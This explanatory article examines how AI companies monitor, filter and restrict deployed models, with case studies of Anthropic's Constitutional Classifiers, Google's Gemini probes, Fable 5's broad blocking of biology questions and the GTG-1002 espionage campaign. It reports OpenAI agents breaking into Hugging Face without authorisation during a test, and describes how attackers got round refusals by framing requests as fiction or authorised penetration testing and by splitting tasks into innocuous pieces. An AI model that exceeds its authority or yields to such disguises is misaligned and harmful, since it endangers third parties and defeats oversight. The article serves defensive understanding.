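# Monitoring, filtering and restricting deployed AI models: does it make AI safer?

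## What the measures are and what they are meant to stop

AI companies keep some control over their models after training them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, do not hand out copies of their most capable models. Customers send requests over the internet to models running in data centres, and the company can record, check or refuse each request.

Companies use that position in three ways. Monitoring means recording what users ask and what the model does, then checking the record for signs of harm. Filtering means checking a request or an answer as it passes and blocking it if it breaks the rules. Access restriction means limiting who may use a model, or which of its capabilities a given user gets. Monitoring does not stop harm by itself. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) sorts twenty ways of governing a model in use and separates those that produce evidence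 from those that intervene, which depend on that evidence. All three measures are safeguards, which a company places around a model to prevent, detect or limit harm, as distinct from how it trained the model to behave. They apply during deployment, when a company makes a trained model available to the public, to chosen customers or to its own staff.

OpenAI restricted access to its models before it released ChatGPT. In February 2019 it published only a small version of its text generator GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse, then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November. In June 2020 it offered the successor, GPT-3, only through an API, which let customers' software send requests to a model run by OpenAI. The company could therefore cut off a customer's access.

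### One request, from the account check to the police

Suppose the owner of a smart television wants to know what data it sends to its manufacturer. He asks a hosted model to decompile the television's software, which means turning machine code back into a form people can read. Privacy researchers make the same request, as do people trying to break into other people's televisions, and both may use the same words.

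The first measures apply to the customer's account. Ansari says providers usually verify who the customer is and keep request logs that they can link to that identity. This check is often minimal. OpenAI sorts its developer customers into six usage tiers, and the thresholds for the paid tiers run from $5 to $1,000 spent, which shows that a customer has a working card but little about what they want to do. Companies also restrict riskier capabilities to users who prove their identity and purpose, an arrangement called trusted access.

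Next, a program called a classifier labels the request as allowed or not. The classifier is often a smaller AI model, but some companies have the main model check requests itself or rely on fixed rules. Google lets its cloud customers adjust the thresholds for four categories of harm, but not its filters for child sexual abuse material and personal data. OpenAI gives developers a free checking service, which protects them only if they call it before or after the main request.

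If the request gets through, the model itself may refuse it, because developers train models to decline certain requests. This training is part of alignment, the effort to get a model to act as its developers and users intend without anyone having to stop it from outside. Refusal can fail when someone uses a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse, for instance by presenting the question as part of a story.

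A second classifier then checks the answer. It may catch what the earlier stages missed, because a disguised question can still produce a plainly harmful answer. Anthropic's service can stop an answer partway through and send the customer's software a code that marks the refusal. Companies call combining measures in this way defence in depth, because every layer must fail for harm to occur. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of November 2026, lists the layers as model alignment, sandboxing (running a program inside limits on what it can reach), blocking safeguards and monitoring. How much protection the combination adds depends on whether the layers fail independently, which is disputed.

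The provider logs the request and the answer. According to the vendor documents that Ansari archived in May 2026, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google keeps its own for 90 days, or 60 for a group of advanced models. Reviewers need these logs because some misuse shows only across many requests. Someone can split a harmful project into harmless-looking questions, and a classifier that checks one message at a time will miss it. OpenAI also offers a zero-retention option, which leaves reviewers with little record of a customer's past requests.

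Later review usually begins with software that ranks the flagged material so that people see the worst of it first. The response then varies by subject and product. When ChatGPT detects a request for child sexual abuse material, it stops the conversation and shows a warning, and OpenAI may suspend the account. If it does, the user gets an email with the reason and a link to appeal, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*. Kumari reports a 24-hour suspension in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, but Business Today found no standard period in OpenAI's help pages. Repeated violations can lead to permanent closure and a report to the police. These steps apply only to personal accounts, not to business or school workspaces, and they don't cover voice mode or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

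OpenAI's responses to signs of violence escalate in a similar way. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone appears to be fixating on hurting people, and that OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no baseline for that number. Without knowing how many conversations OpenAI reviewed, or how many referrals turned out to matter, readers can't tell whether 200 reflects vigilance, overreaction or neglect.

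### Wrong flags and missed cases

*Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (vpnlab.io editorial team, 2026) summarises reporting by the news site 404 Media that Claude's coding tool refused to decompile programs for some users, and that some Codex users received warnings or lost their accounts for "cyber abuse". One of them had been taking apart the software of Samsung televisions. An OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" and said that OpenAI permits such work.

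A false positive is a harmless request, answer or user that a system flags or blocks. A missed case is a harmful one that the system does not detect. An alarm gate in a clothes shop can make both errors. It may beep at a paying customer because the cashier forgot to remove a tag, and stay silent when a thief carries clothes out in a foil-lined bag.

Suppose a shop's anti-theft gate works well and seldom beeps at honest customers. Most of its beeps may still be false alarms, because honest customers far outnumber thieves. The share of thieves among everyone who passes is called the base rate, and the higher it is, the more likely a beep is to be correct. If half the customers stole, the same gate would nearly always be right. A chatbot with millions of users is much more like an ordinary shop. Few of its requests are really dangerous, so most of the flags from even an accurate classifier can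 be wrong.

Making a filter more sensitive catches more harmful content but also blocks more legitimate content, and making it less sensitive does the reverse. Improving one without worsening the other requires a more accurate filter. OpenAI says it has built one for images of child abuse, which it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Kumari reports that the new classifier cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding roughly as many abusive ones, so a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse as before. These figures come from OpenAI's own early tests and don't measure how many abusive images both the old and new systems miss.

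Missed cases are harder to count than false positives, which come to light when banned customers complain. One remedy is to inspect some of the traffic that raised no alarm. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI does this when it monitors its own agents, sending a random 5% of the activity that passed the first screen for further review. Outsiders can also test a product. In one such test, reported in CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*, the non-profit Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late, or not at all, to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

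The harm done by each of the two errors depends on the stage. A wrongly refused answer may waste a minute of a user's time, a mistaken ban can take away the tools he works with, and a mistaken referral can lead to a visit from the police. It therefore makes sense to accept many false alarms early on, provided that a more careful check follows before anyone acts on them. Correcting an error can also require the user to give up some privacy. OpenAI estimates from behaviour whether a user is under 18, and adults wrongly placed in the teen version can leave it by confirming their age with an outside verification company.

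### A person misusing the model, and a model exceeding its authority

The danger discussed so far is that someone will deliberately use a model to do harm. The other danger is that the model itself will do things nobody authorised. This became a practical concern with agents, which are models that run commands, browse the web and change files with little supervision. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although no customer had asked them to.

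Measures that work against misuse can be nearly useless against an agent that exceeds its authority. Banning the user doesn't help if the user is honest or works for the laboratory. A classifier that screens requests misses the problem, because the request is ordinary and the harm lies in the steps the agent takes afterwards. An agent can also exceed its authority during training, before any customer has access to the model and could misuse it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for severe risks, partly reflects this difference in timing. It bars the release of a model with "High" capabilities until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For "Critical" capabilities, the top level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

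Limiting what a model can reach is the counterpart of restricting access to the model, and is meant to stop an agent from exceeding its authority. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes such limits for a coding agent on a user's computer. In a typical project, the default settings let the agent change files inside the project folder, keep certain control files read-only and switch off network access. Without network access, the agent can't upload private data, but it also can't download the software components that legitimate work often needs. OpenAI admits that the sandbox has gaps. An agent could plant malicious code in a component inside the project folder, and the user's own editor might then run that code outside the sandbox.

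Monitoring also changes, because the reviewer examines the agent's written reasoning and tool use instead of the customer's messages, which it would examine for misuse. OpenAI's system starts with activation probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal numerical state instead of its text and need very little compute. The system passes what they flag to an AI reviewer and then to an investigating agent. All of this depends on monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Ansari is cautious about this because current evidence does not establish that a model's written reasoning matches the computation behind its answer.

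| Measure | Against a person misusing the model | Against a model exceeding its authority |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks and trusted access | Keep some users out and identify others | Little use: the user may be honest |
| Filters on requests and answers | Block harmful questions and answers | Weak: the instruction may look harmless |
| Logs and later review | Reveal patterns across many requests | Reveal what an agent did, perhaps too late |
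| Monitoring of reasoning and tool use | Helps when a user directs an agent to do harm | Main means of detection |
| Sandboxes and permissions | Limit the damage a misused agent can do | Main means of prevention outside the model |

For years companies prepared mostly for misuse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the safety policies of twelve AI companies and judged their measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped", with open research questions in place of commitments. By November 2026, however, OpenAI was monitoring its models in most uses inside and outside the company, including every internal use that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. It had concluded from the July attack that isolated computing environments alone could not contain such models.

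### The argument over the measures

Supporters say that the measures work now, on finished models, while research on making the models themselves trustworthy continues. A company can also update them as attacks change. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones, though the model had changed too. Supporters add that restrictions give software makers time to repair weaknesses and governments time to prepare before a capability spreads.

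Critics reply that capable attackers get round the measures; Ansari, who crossed three levels of attacker skill with four roles an attacker might have, rates output filtering adequate in only two of the twelve combinations. The measures also burden honest users, as the people with the televisions found. Someone whom one company blocks can often get the same capability elsewhere, above all from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. Finally, the critics say, the measures give false assurance: the median company in the review by Stelling and colleagues scored 18% against criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, with commitments often too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. (That score grades what companies have put in writing, and their practice may be better or worse.)

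General arguments like these do not settle much, because a filter on weapons questions and a ban on a hacker's account can succeed or fail for different reasons. Asking the same three questions about each measure makes them comparable.

Counts of blocked requests or closed accounts only partly show what a measure stopped or detected, because some of the users affected were harmless and others came back under a new name.

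The downsides of these measures include refused work, lost accounts and lost privacy, as well as the staff and computing power needed to run the checks.

The effect of a block depends partly on whether the actor could have gone elsewhere. For a person, the measure of this is uplift, or how much better they do at a harmful task with the model than with other available means. If a free model would have served just as well, the block only delays them by a few hours. For an AI agent, the alternative is another way out, such as a network connection left open by mistake.

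## Filtering requests for weapons knowledge: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But when Anthropic tried 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts on a Claude model with no other protection, 86% succeeded. To guard against such jailbreaks, the company put separate classifiers around the model and trained them on examples written from a list of rules. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) calls this list a constitution, which gives the system its name.

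### From written rules to a filter

The constitution describes, in ordinary language, which classes of content the classifiers should allow and which they should block. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic has Claude write many made-up requests and answers for each class. It then translates them into other languages and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise a forbidden subject in unfamiliar wording.

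Anthropic trains two classifiers on these examples. The input classifier checks the user's request, and the output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer midway. To keep false positives down, Anthropic also trains both on harmless requests supplied by a contractor.

Because the classifiers are trained on examples generated from written rules, Anthropic can respond to a new kind of attack by changing the rules, generating new examples and retraining, without waiting to collect real weapons requests from its customers. However, these invented conversations may not resemble what chemists and biologists actually ask.

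### What attackers managed in 2025

Anthropic's tests looked for universal jailbreaks. Someone trying to make a weapon needs answers to many questions, so a trick that works on only one is of limited use. The company gave outside testers a prototype and ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Anthropic counted only those who had sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. None of them found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing power to be practical.

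Anthropic then built a lighter version and ran the 10,000 automated prompts against it. The success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. On real traffic, the guarded model refused 0.38 percentage points more conversations than the unguarded one, or about 19 in the sample of 5,000, too few to be statistically significant. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. These figures can't be combined with the results of the 3,000 hours of human testing, because people attacked the impractical prototype, not the lighter version, which was tested only with software.

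Anthropic then ran a week-long public challenge in February 2025, in which anyone could try to get a Claude model guarded by the classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got through all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The 339 people who got through at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total.

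Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also did not change the classifiers during the week, although in normal service it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them and fix any weakness those users had found. Both points are fair, but the participants were competing for prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 over a few days, and a state weapons programme would have far more money and time.

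### A cheap first look at every exchange

In January 2026 Anthropic's researchers described a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). They trace many of the successful attacks on the old design to the fact that neither classifier saw the whole exchange, so an attacker could make the question and the answer each look harmless on its own. They first tried an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It more than halved the rate at which testers found serious gaps, but took 50% more compute to run than the old pair.

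Attackers who disguise their requests to get past a filter get worse answers from the model. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of hard science questions, but it scored 32.3% and 49% under two of the attacks. Cunningham and colleagues are not very reassured by the drop, because the gap between the two lower scores suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the quality of the answers less.

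The final system reduces the cost by looking closely at only a small part of the traffic. It works as follows.

An activation probe screens every exchange while the model is writing. To produce text, a model computes long lists of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds little computation. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They also smooth the score over neighbouring tokens so that a single alarming word does not trigger the probe.

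If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model in the Claude family. This happened to about 5.5% of traffic. The designers could set a low threshold because passing it only triggers this second check.

Finally, the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The system blocks the exchange if the combined score is above a cut-off. For example, if the cut-off were zero and the probe gave a worrying +2 and the classifier a reassuring −3, the combined score would be (0.55 × 2) − (0.45 × 3) = −0.25, and the system would allow the answer. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On a fixed collection of attacks, their scores agreed less than those of two ordinary classifiers. But an attack designed to beat both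 at once might make their mistakes coincide more often.

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody in the bounty programme found a method that worked on all eight.

| System | Computing cost, with the 2025 design as 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | Share of production traffic refused |
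|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then combined score | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic reports the reduction in computing against several baselines. The final system uses about 3.5% as much computing as the 2025 classifiers when the same team measures both. The abstract of Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a 40x reduction relative to the exchange classifier, which used the most computing of the four. The paper also reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.0. The earlier figure of 23.7% was relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which takes less computing to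 run, so the fall from 23.7% to 1% partly reflects the change of model.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's announcement suggests. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The first number is the difference in refusal rate between guarded and unguarded conversations in the 2025 sample. The second is the share of all Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic that the new system flagged during a month of shadow deployment, in which a filter judges real traffic without affecting what users see. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the 2025 design on production traffic, it refused 0.073%, so the drop is about a third. Two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as a rate on harmless queries, but in the paper it is a share of all queries, including any harmful ones.

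The security result needs similar caution because testers found only one serious gap in 198,000 attempts. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the two-classifier version before it, they would have expected to find one or two. At the 2025 design's rate, they would have expected three or four. The result is encouraging, but luck could account for much of the apparent improvement.

Some attackers are stronger than bounty hunters. No bounty hunter found a universal jailbreak for the two-classifier version, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic's team also learned that ordinary software bugs around the classifiers could let harmful requests through, however good the classifiers were.

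### Google's probes for Gemini

Google has developed a similar design to guard against cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with such attacks, and reports that this research informed the probes Google now uses in its products. These probes examine only the user's input, so they cannot detect an answer that turns harmful partway through.

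Defenders and attackers often word their requests alike, so the researchers decided in advance how bad each kind of error was. In choosing a threshold, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack, and 25 times worse than a false alarm on a legitimate security question. They reasoned that because real attacks are so rare, ordinary users should almost never trigger the filter.

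The selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests and 6.7% of legitimate security questions, a rate about ten times as high. It missed 8.6% of short, plainly worded attack requests, 26% of conversations that became malicious over several messages, and 42% of requests that an AI had rewritten to get past a filter. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model given the same task, missed the same share of the plain requests and about half as many of the other two kinds, but it wrongly flagged 14% of the legitimate security questions.

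Attacks in very long inputs were especially hard to detect. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole text missed 99% of them, because a short harmful passage barely changed the average. Probes that used the score of the stretch that scored as most harmful did much better, and the selected one missed 3%.

Like Anthropic, Google got its best results by using a probe for the clear cases and a language model for the doubtful ones. Combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the probe made slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap. Both laboratories arrived at the same arrangement, which is good evidence that companies can afford to check every request, but weaker evidence that the arrangement is secure. Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt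 to the defence. Their miss rates can't be compared with Anthropic's vulnerability counts, because Google measured the share of individual requests that got past, while Anthropic counted methods that worked on most of a set of questions.

### Harmless exchanges blocked for each harmful one

A refusal rate of 0.05% means that one exchange in 2,000 is blocked. If blocks were spread evenly across users, someone who had 20 exchanges a day would be blocked about once in 100 days. How many of the blocks are justified depends on how common harmful requests are, which Anthropic's figures do not include.

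Suppose, for illustration, that a service handles 10 million exchanges a day and its filter blocks 0.05% of them, or 5,000. Suppose also that one exchange in 100,000, or 100 a day, is a real attempt to get weapons knowledge. If the filter catches 95 of these, the other 4,905 blocked exchanges are harmless, about 52 for each harmful one blocked. The next table repeats the calculation for other base rates.

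| Assumed share of harmful exchanges | Harmful exchanges a day | Harmful exchanges blocked (95%) | Harmless exchanges blocked | Harmless blocks per harmful block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 4,050 | about 4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 95 | 4,905 | about 52 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 9 or 10 | about 4,990 | about 525 |

The ratio of harmless to harmful exchanges blocked varies by a factor of more than 100 while the refusal rate stays the same. An outsider who knows only the refusal rate therefore can't tell whether the filter mostly blocks harmful or harmless exchanges. The share of harmful exchanges the filter catches matters much less. If the filter in the middle row caught only half of them, it would block 99 harmless exchanges for each harmful one instead of 52.

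Even a ratio of 525 to 1 might be acceptable, because most of the people wrongly blocked lose only a few minutes, while a biological attack could kill a great many people. But that holds only if blocking harmless users does little damage and the blocked answers would have helped someone cause harm. Both assumptions came into question in 2026.

### Biology on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model under two names. Mythos 5 went to a few vetted partners, and Fable 5 went on general release with extra filters on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with "almost all biology queries blocked". The system passed blocked queries to a less capable Claude model, which answered them instead.

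Anthropic set the filter to block suspicious requests and also a band of requests that were very likely harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Its reason was that a dangerous step in biology can look exactly like a step in ordinary research, so a capable attacker can disguise a dangerous request as such research. For example, scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months.

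The margin was wide enough to block many ordinary biology questions. Around the launch of Fable 5, a tester using the name seconds0 gave it 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark. The filter blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Such a small test by an anonymous author would be weak evidence on its own, but it fits Anthropic's own account. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calls the range of diverted biology questions "sometimes comically" broad.

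According to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is an average across all subjects, so it hides how much the effect varied between users. Someone who only wanted help with econometrics might never have noticed a filter, while a biology teacher would have found the model nearly useless for lessons. The figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% of exchanges, because a session can contain many exchanges and the 5% figure also counts sessions that triggered the cybersecurity filters. Fable 5 also reduced users' privacy, because they had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

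On 7 August Anthropic announced a narrower filter. It had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut biology-related diversions by about 85%. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology now mostly get through. The change came two months after launch, and that speed is a point in favour of working from written rules. But the 85% measures only how much less often the filter fires. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally fires on harmful requests and on dual-use ones, which could serve either research or a weapon, but it doesn't report how often the filter misses them.

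Professional biologists gained much less. Anthropic's support page still lists virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design among the blocked subjects, and advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research. Life scientists can get looser biology safeguards on other Claude models through a verification programme. No similar programme covers Fable 5 yet, so the people who could gain most from its knowledge of biology can't use it.

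### Is there uplift to prevent?

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work through tasks that model the steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the rest had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured the help that such filters are meant to remove.

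Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The AI often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and materials, and novices were poorly equipped to notice the errors.

The models may still have helped. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, but so few did in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did show signs of a modest benefit short of completion. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked and was better at keeping cells alive. In a post hoc analysis of all the tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to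 2.62. That range includes both a slight hindrance and a more than twofold gain.

Computer-based tests gave very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on three of four benchmarks they beat experts who had worked without AI. The study was small, with ten people from non-scientific backgrounds and 47 from technical ones, but the effect was large enough to show clearly.

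The two results are compatible, because someone with an AI model can pick the right answer about a procedure and still ruin the cells when carrying it out. A filter can remove written advice but doesn't affect manual skill, which seems to have been the harder part in the laboratory. That limits how much a filter on mid-2025 models could have achieved against novices. Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the safeguards on the models they used. This is little evidence about Constitutional Classifiers in particular, because participants mixed models from several companies and only 11% used Claude Opus 4, the strongest Claude model on offer.

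The risk may have changed with newer models, and Anthropic now worries about more kinds of attacker. In 2025 the company hoped its classifiers would let it release models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. By June 2026 it was also worried about people with laboratories and money. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, says that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The trade outlet HLTH (2026) reports that, for this reason, the company no longer considered its existing bioweapons safeguards sufficient. Two months later Anthropic said that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable anywhere else.

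Anthropic defines two levels of chemical and biological weapons risk. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new ones. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as reaching CB-1 but not CB-2, which it called "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It was also unsure about CB-1. *Behold Mythos!*, *The Batch*'s account of the release, reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop chemical or biological weapons. In September, Anthropic placed the next version, Mythos 5.1, between the same two levels, again with some uncertainty, and kept the same biological safeguards on its public counterpart.

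The evidence behind these judgments is thin in places. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that most of the case for putting the model below CB-2 rests on evaluations by human experts. There may have been fewer than ten of them, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few experts, Anthropic could have overestimated or underestimated the risk. The laboratory trial can't resolve this uncertainty, because it tested novices using models that Anthropic has since replaced several times. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

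The shift from novices to well-resourced attackers also makes filtering harder. A novice would struggle to break the 2026 classifiers, which took paid testers many hours to damage at all. But the best evidence on novices, though now old, shows that models give them little help for a filter to remove. A state weapons programme already employs people who can keep cells alive, so good written advice might help it far more. It could also hire people to attack the filter, present its questions as vaccine research, or run an open-weight model with no provider watching. Anthropic's wide safety margin on Fable 5 is a response to such disguised questions, and the burden falls mostly on honest biologists. Whether this is justified depends heavily on how much a 2026 model helps trained scientists in a laboratory, which a trial like Hong's could measure.

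## Detecting misuse by customers: the 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. After investigating, the company concluded that hackers working for the Chinese state were using the agent to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published two months later, is the source of most of what the public knows about the case.

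Anthropic named the group GTG-1002. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's label for people who misuse AI. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. Some coverage confused the number of targets with the number of breaches. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by saying that the hackers used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations.

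Human operators chose the targets and built a program that divided each attack into technical tasks, assigned these to several copies of Claude and tracked the results. Claude mostly ran freely available security-testing tools. It mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by likely intelligence value. The operators approved important moves, such as going from examining a network to breaking into it. They made perhaps four to six such decisions per target, according to Anthropic's shorter web summary.

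Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the number and pace of requests, but it doesn't explain what it counted as a unit of work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes. The estimate leaves out building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part and that people did it. He thought the attacks would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude. Claude also made mistakes that slowed the operators, such as claiming to have found passwords that didn't work.

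### From single messages to whole accounts

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to take part in attacks. The operators got round this by claiming to work for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences. They also split the work into small pieces without explaining the purpose of each. Professional testers make the same requests, so a filter that judges one message at a time could not stop the intruders without also blocking the testers, as Fable 5's filter blocked biologists.

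Splitting up the work hides the purpose of each request but leaves all the requests in the log. Suppose an intrusion has five steps, and each week one programmer in 20 asks a model for help with any given step. If the steps were unrelated, only one programmer in 3.2 million would ask for help with all five in the same week, so an alarm triggered by the combination would hardly ever go off by mistake.

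However, the steps are related, because a hired tester carries out all five as part of the job. The combination therefore distinguishes an intruder from an ordinary programmer but not from a tester, which GTG-1002 claimed to be. To tell an intruder from a tester, the provider needs other facts, such as how many unrelated organisations the account is probing and whether they agreed to it. GTG-1002 worked on several targets at once, and at its peak it often sent more than one request a second. Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, but doesn't say which signal revealed it.

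Choosing the right signals of misuse is hard. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru, Moix and Klein studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. GTG-1002 scored 100. It used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. An alarm that counted techniques would therefore not have picked out the most dangerous group in the sample.

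GTG-1002 stood out because it chained the techniques together with little human help. Anthropic is now developing signals to detect this behaviour, including long runs of steps without human input and decisions by the model about where in a network to go next. It is unclear whether these signals would have helped Anthropic catch the group sooner. The risk score depends partly on the damage done, which Anthropic knew only after its investigation.

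Attackers can also divide the work among accounts so that no single account contains the whole pattern. Investigators then look for links, such as shared servers or similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes about 70 news websites that looked independent but whose articles came from a single Claude account. Investigators linked the sites through their shared hosting. In another case, a network of fake dating apps had Claude pose as real people and write about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the fraud.

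Some cases begin with a tip from outside. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after hearing from researchers who track the Wagner mercenary group. The investigation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began after a lead from WhatsApp, and OpenAI later shared what it learned with other companies and the authorities.

Much of what companies share consists of indicators of compromise, which are traces of particular attackers, such as the addresses of the computers they used or the tools they left behind. An organisation that finds the same traces in its own records can infer that the same group attacked it. Sharing them can therefore help victims the AI company doesn't know about, which a ban can't do.

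### What a ban can and can't stop

Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign. During that time, it banned the accounts it found, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

Because Claude is a hosted model, the hackers' requests passed through Anthropic's service, so the company could reconstruct what Claude had done inside the victims' networks and cut off the hackers' access. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company would have held those records, and the victims would have had to discover the intrusions themselves.

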